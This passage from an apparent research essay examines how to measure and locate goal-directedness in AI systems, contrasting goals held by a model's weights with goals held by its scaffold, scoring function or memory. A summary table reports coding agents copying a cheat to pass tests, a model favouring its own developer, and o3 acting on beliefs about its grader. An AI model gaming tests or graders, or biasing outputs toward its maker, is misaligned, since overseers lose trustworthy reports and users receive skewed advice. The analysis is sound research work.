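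MacDermott and colleagues warn that the goal-directedness score depends on which variables the observer includes. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so they doubt that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is really aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the situation.

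Other researchers have tried to measure more than behavior. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks and then checks whether it uses them on the full task, because a model may fail from lack of skill rather than lack of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent moving through a grid. The agent's activations contained a rough map of its position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. When it reasoned before acting, the activations shifted from spatial information towards the choice of the next move.

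### What the observer chooses

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same moves can fit all three descriptions. Another reason is that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the related point that one can draw the boundary between almost any agent and its surroundings in several plausible ways.

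Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes gas in two chambers connected by a small door. A demon, borrowed from a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell, opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever the molecules started. Someone who sees only the gas could predict this well by assuming that the gas wants to shrink, but someone who also sees the demon and its memory finds no such tendency, because the memory still records where each molecule came from.

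Samengo is right that the observer chose the boundary. But whichever boundary they chose, both observers should expect the gas to spread out again if someone removes the demon and leaves the door open. An observer who expects it to stay on the left because it wants to be there is wrong. Samengo makes a similar point by imagining that the demon takes weekends off. Describing the gas as wanting to shrink then gives less accurate predictions, and the observer needs a better description.

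The random mouse works the same way. One person may say that the mouse seeks cheese with the loop's help, and another that the loop seeks cheese using the mouse. They can't settle this by examining the system more closely, but both have to accept that without the loop, the mouse will find the cheese half the time.

Experiments of this kind also answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about detail. For example, replacing the cheese with a different cheese shows whether the mouse was after that particular piece. Rajcic and Søgaard are still right that no finite set of experiments rules out every alternative description, so anyone who attributes a goal should list the changes under which that attribution was tested.

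### Which goal claims survive a change of loop

For an AI system, the most useful changes are to keep the model and replace what surrounds it, and then to do the reverse:

| Behavior | Same model, different surroundings | Same surroundings, different model | Where the goal or tendency lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch looks for large cap sets | Stops when the scoring function changes | Continues, with similar results from other code models | The verifier |
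| A Smallville resident campaigns for election | Should stop if someone deletes the goal | Should continue if the new model is capable enough | The stored text |
| Coding agents copy an accepted cheat | 94% cheated, but only 4% with a record of honest work | Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time | The model and the record together |
| Claude favors Anthropic | Appears in plain questions and in Claude Code, but an instruction can remove it | GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI in plain questions | Mostly the model |
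| o3 follows what it believes about a grader | Appears without any selection among outputs | Much weaker in an earlier version of the model | The model |

The Smallville entries are predictions, and the others are based on experiments, not all of which were designed to test this. Nobody seems to have run the full set of swaps on a single system.

The first two descriptions apply only to the whole system. It is reasonable to say that FunSearch aims at large cap sets, but misleading to say that its language model does, because replacing the scoring function is enough to redirect the system.

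Claims about the model itself need more evidence. Mazeika and colleagues showed that a model's rankings are stable across many questions of one kind. That supports calling them the model's preferences, but Zhou and Ackerman's results make it hard to call them goals. To count as goals, the same rankings would have to predict what the model does when it writes, uses tools or works inside different scaffolds.

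A goal that belongs to the whole system disappears when someone changes the scoring function or the stored text, while a goal in the weights remains wherever the model is used. If a company finds that its purchasing agent favors one supplier because of a sentence in the agent's memory, it can delete the sentence. If the preference came from training, every other company that uses the same model may have the problem too, even if its scaffold never mentions the supplier.
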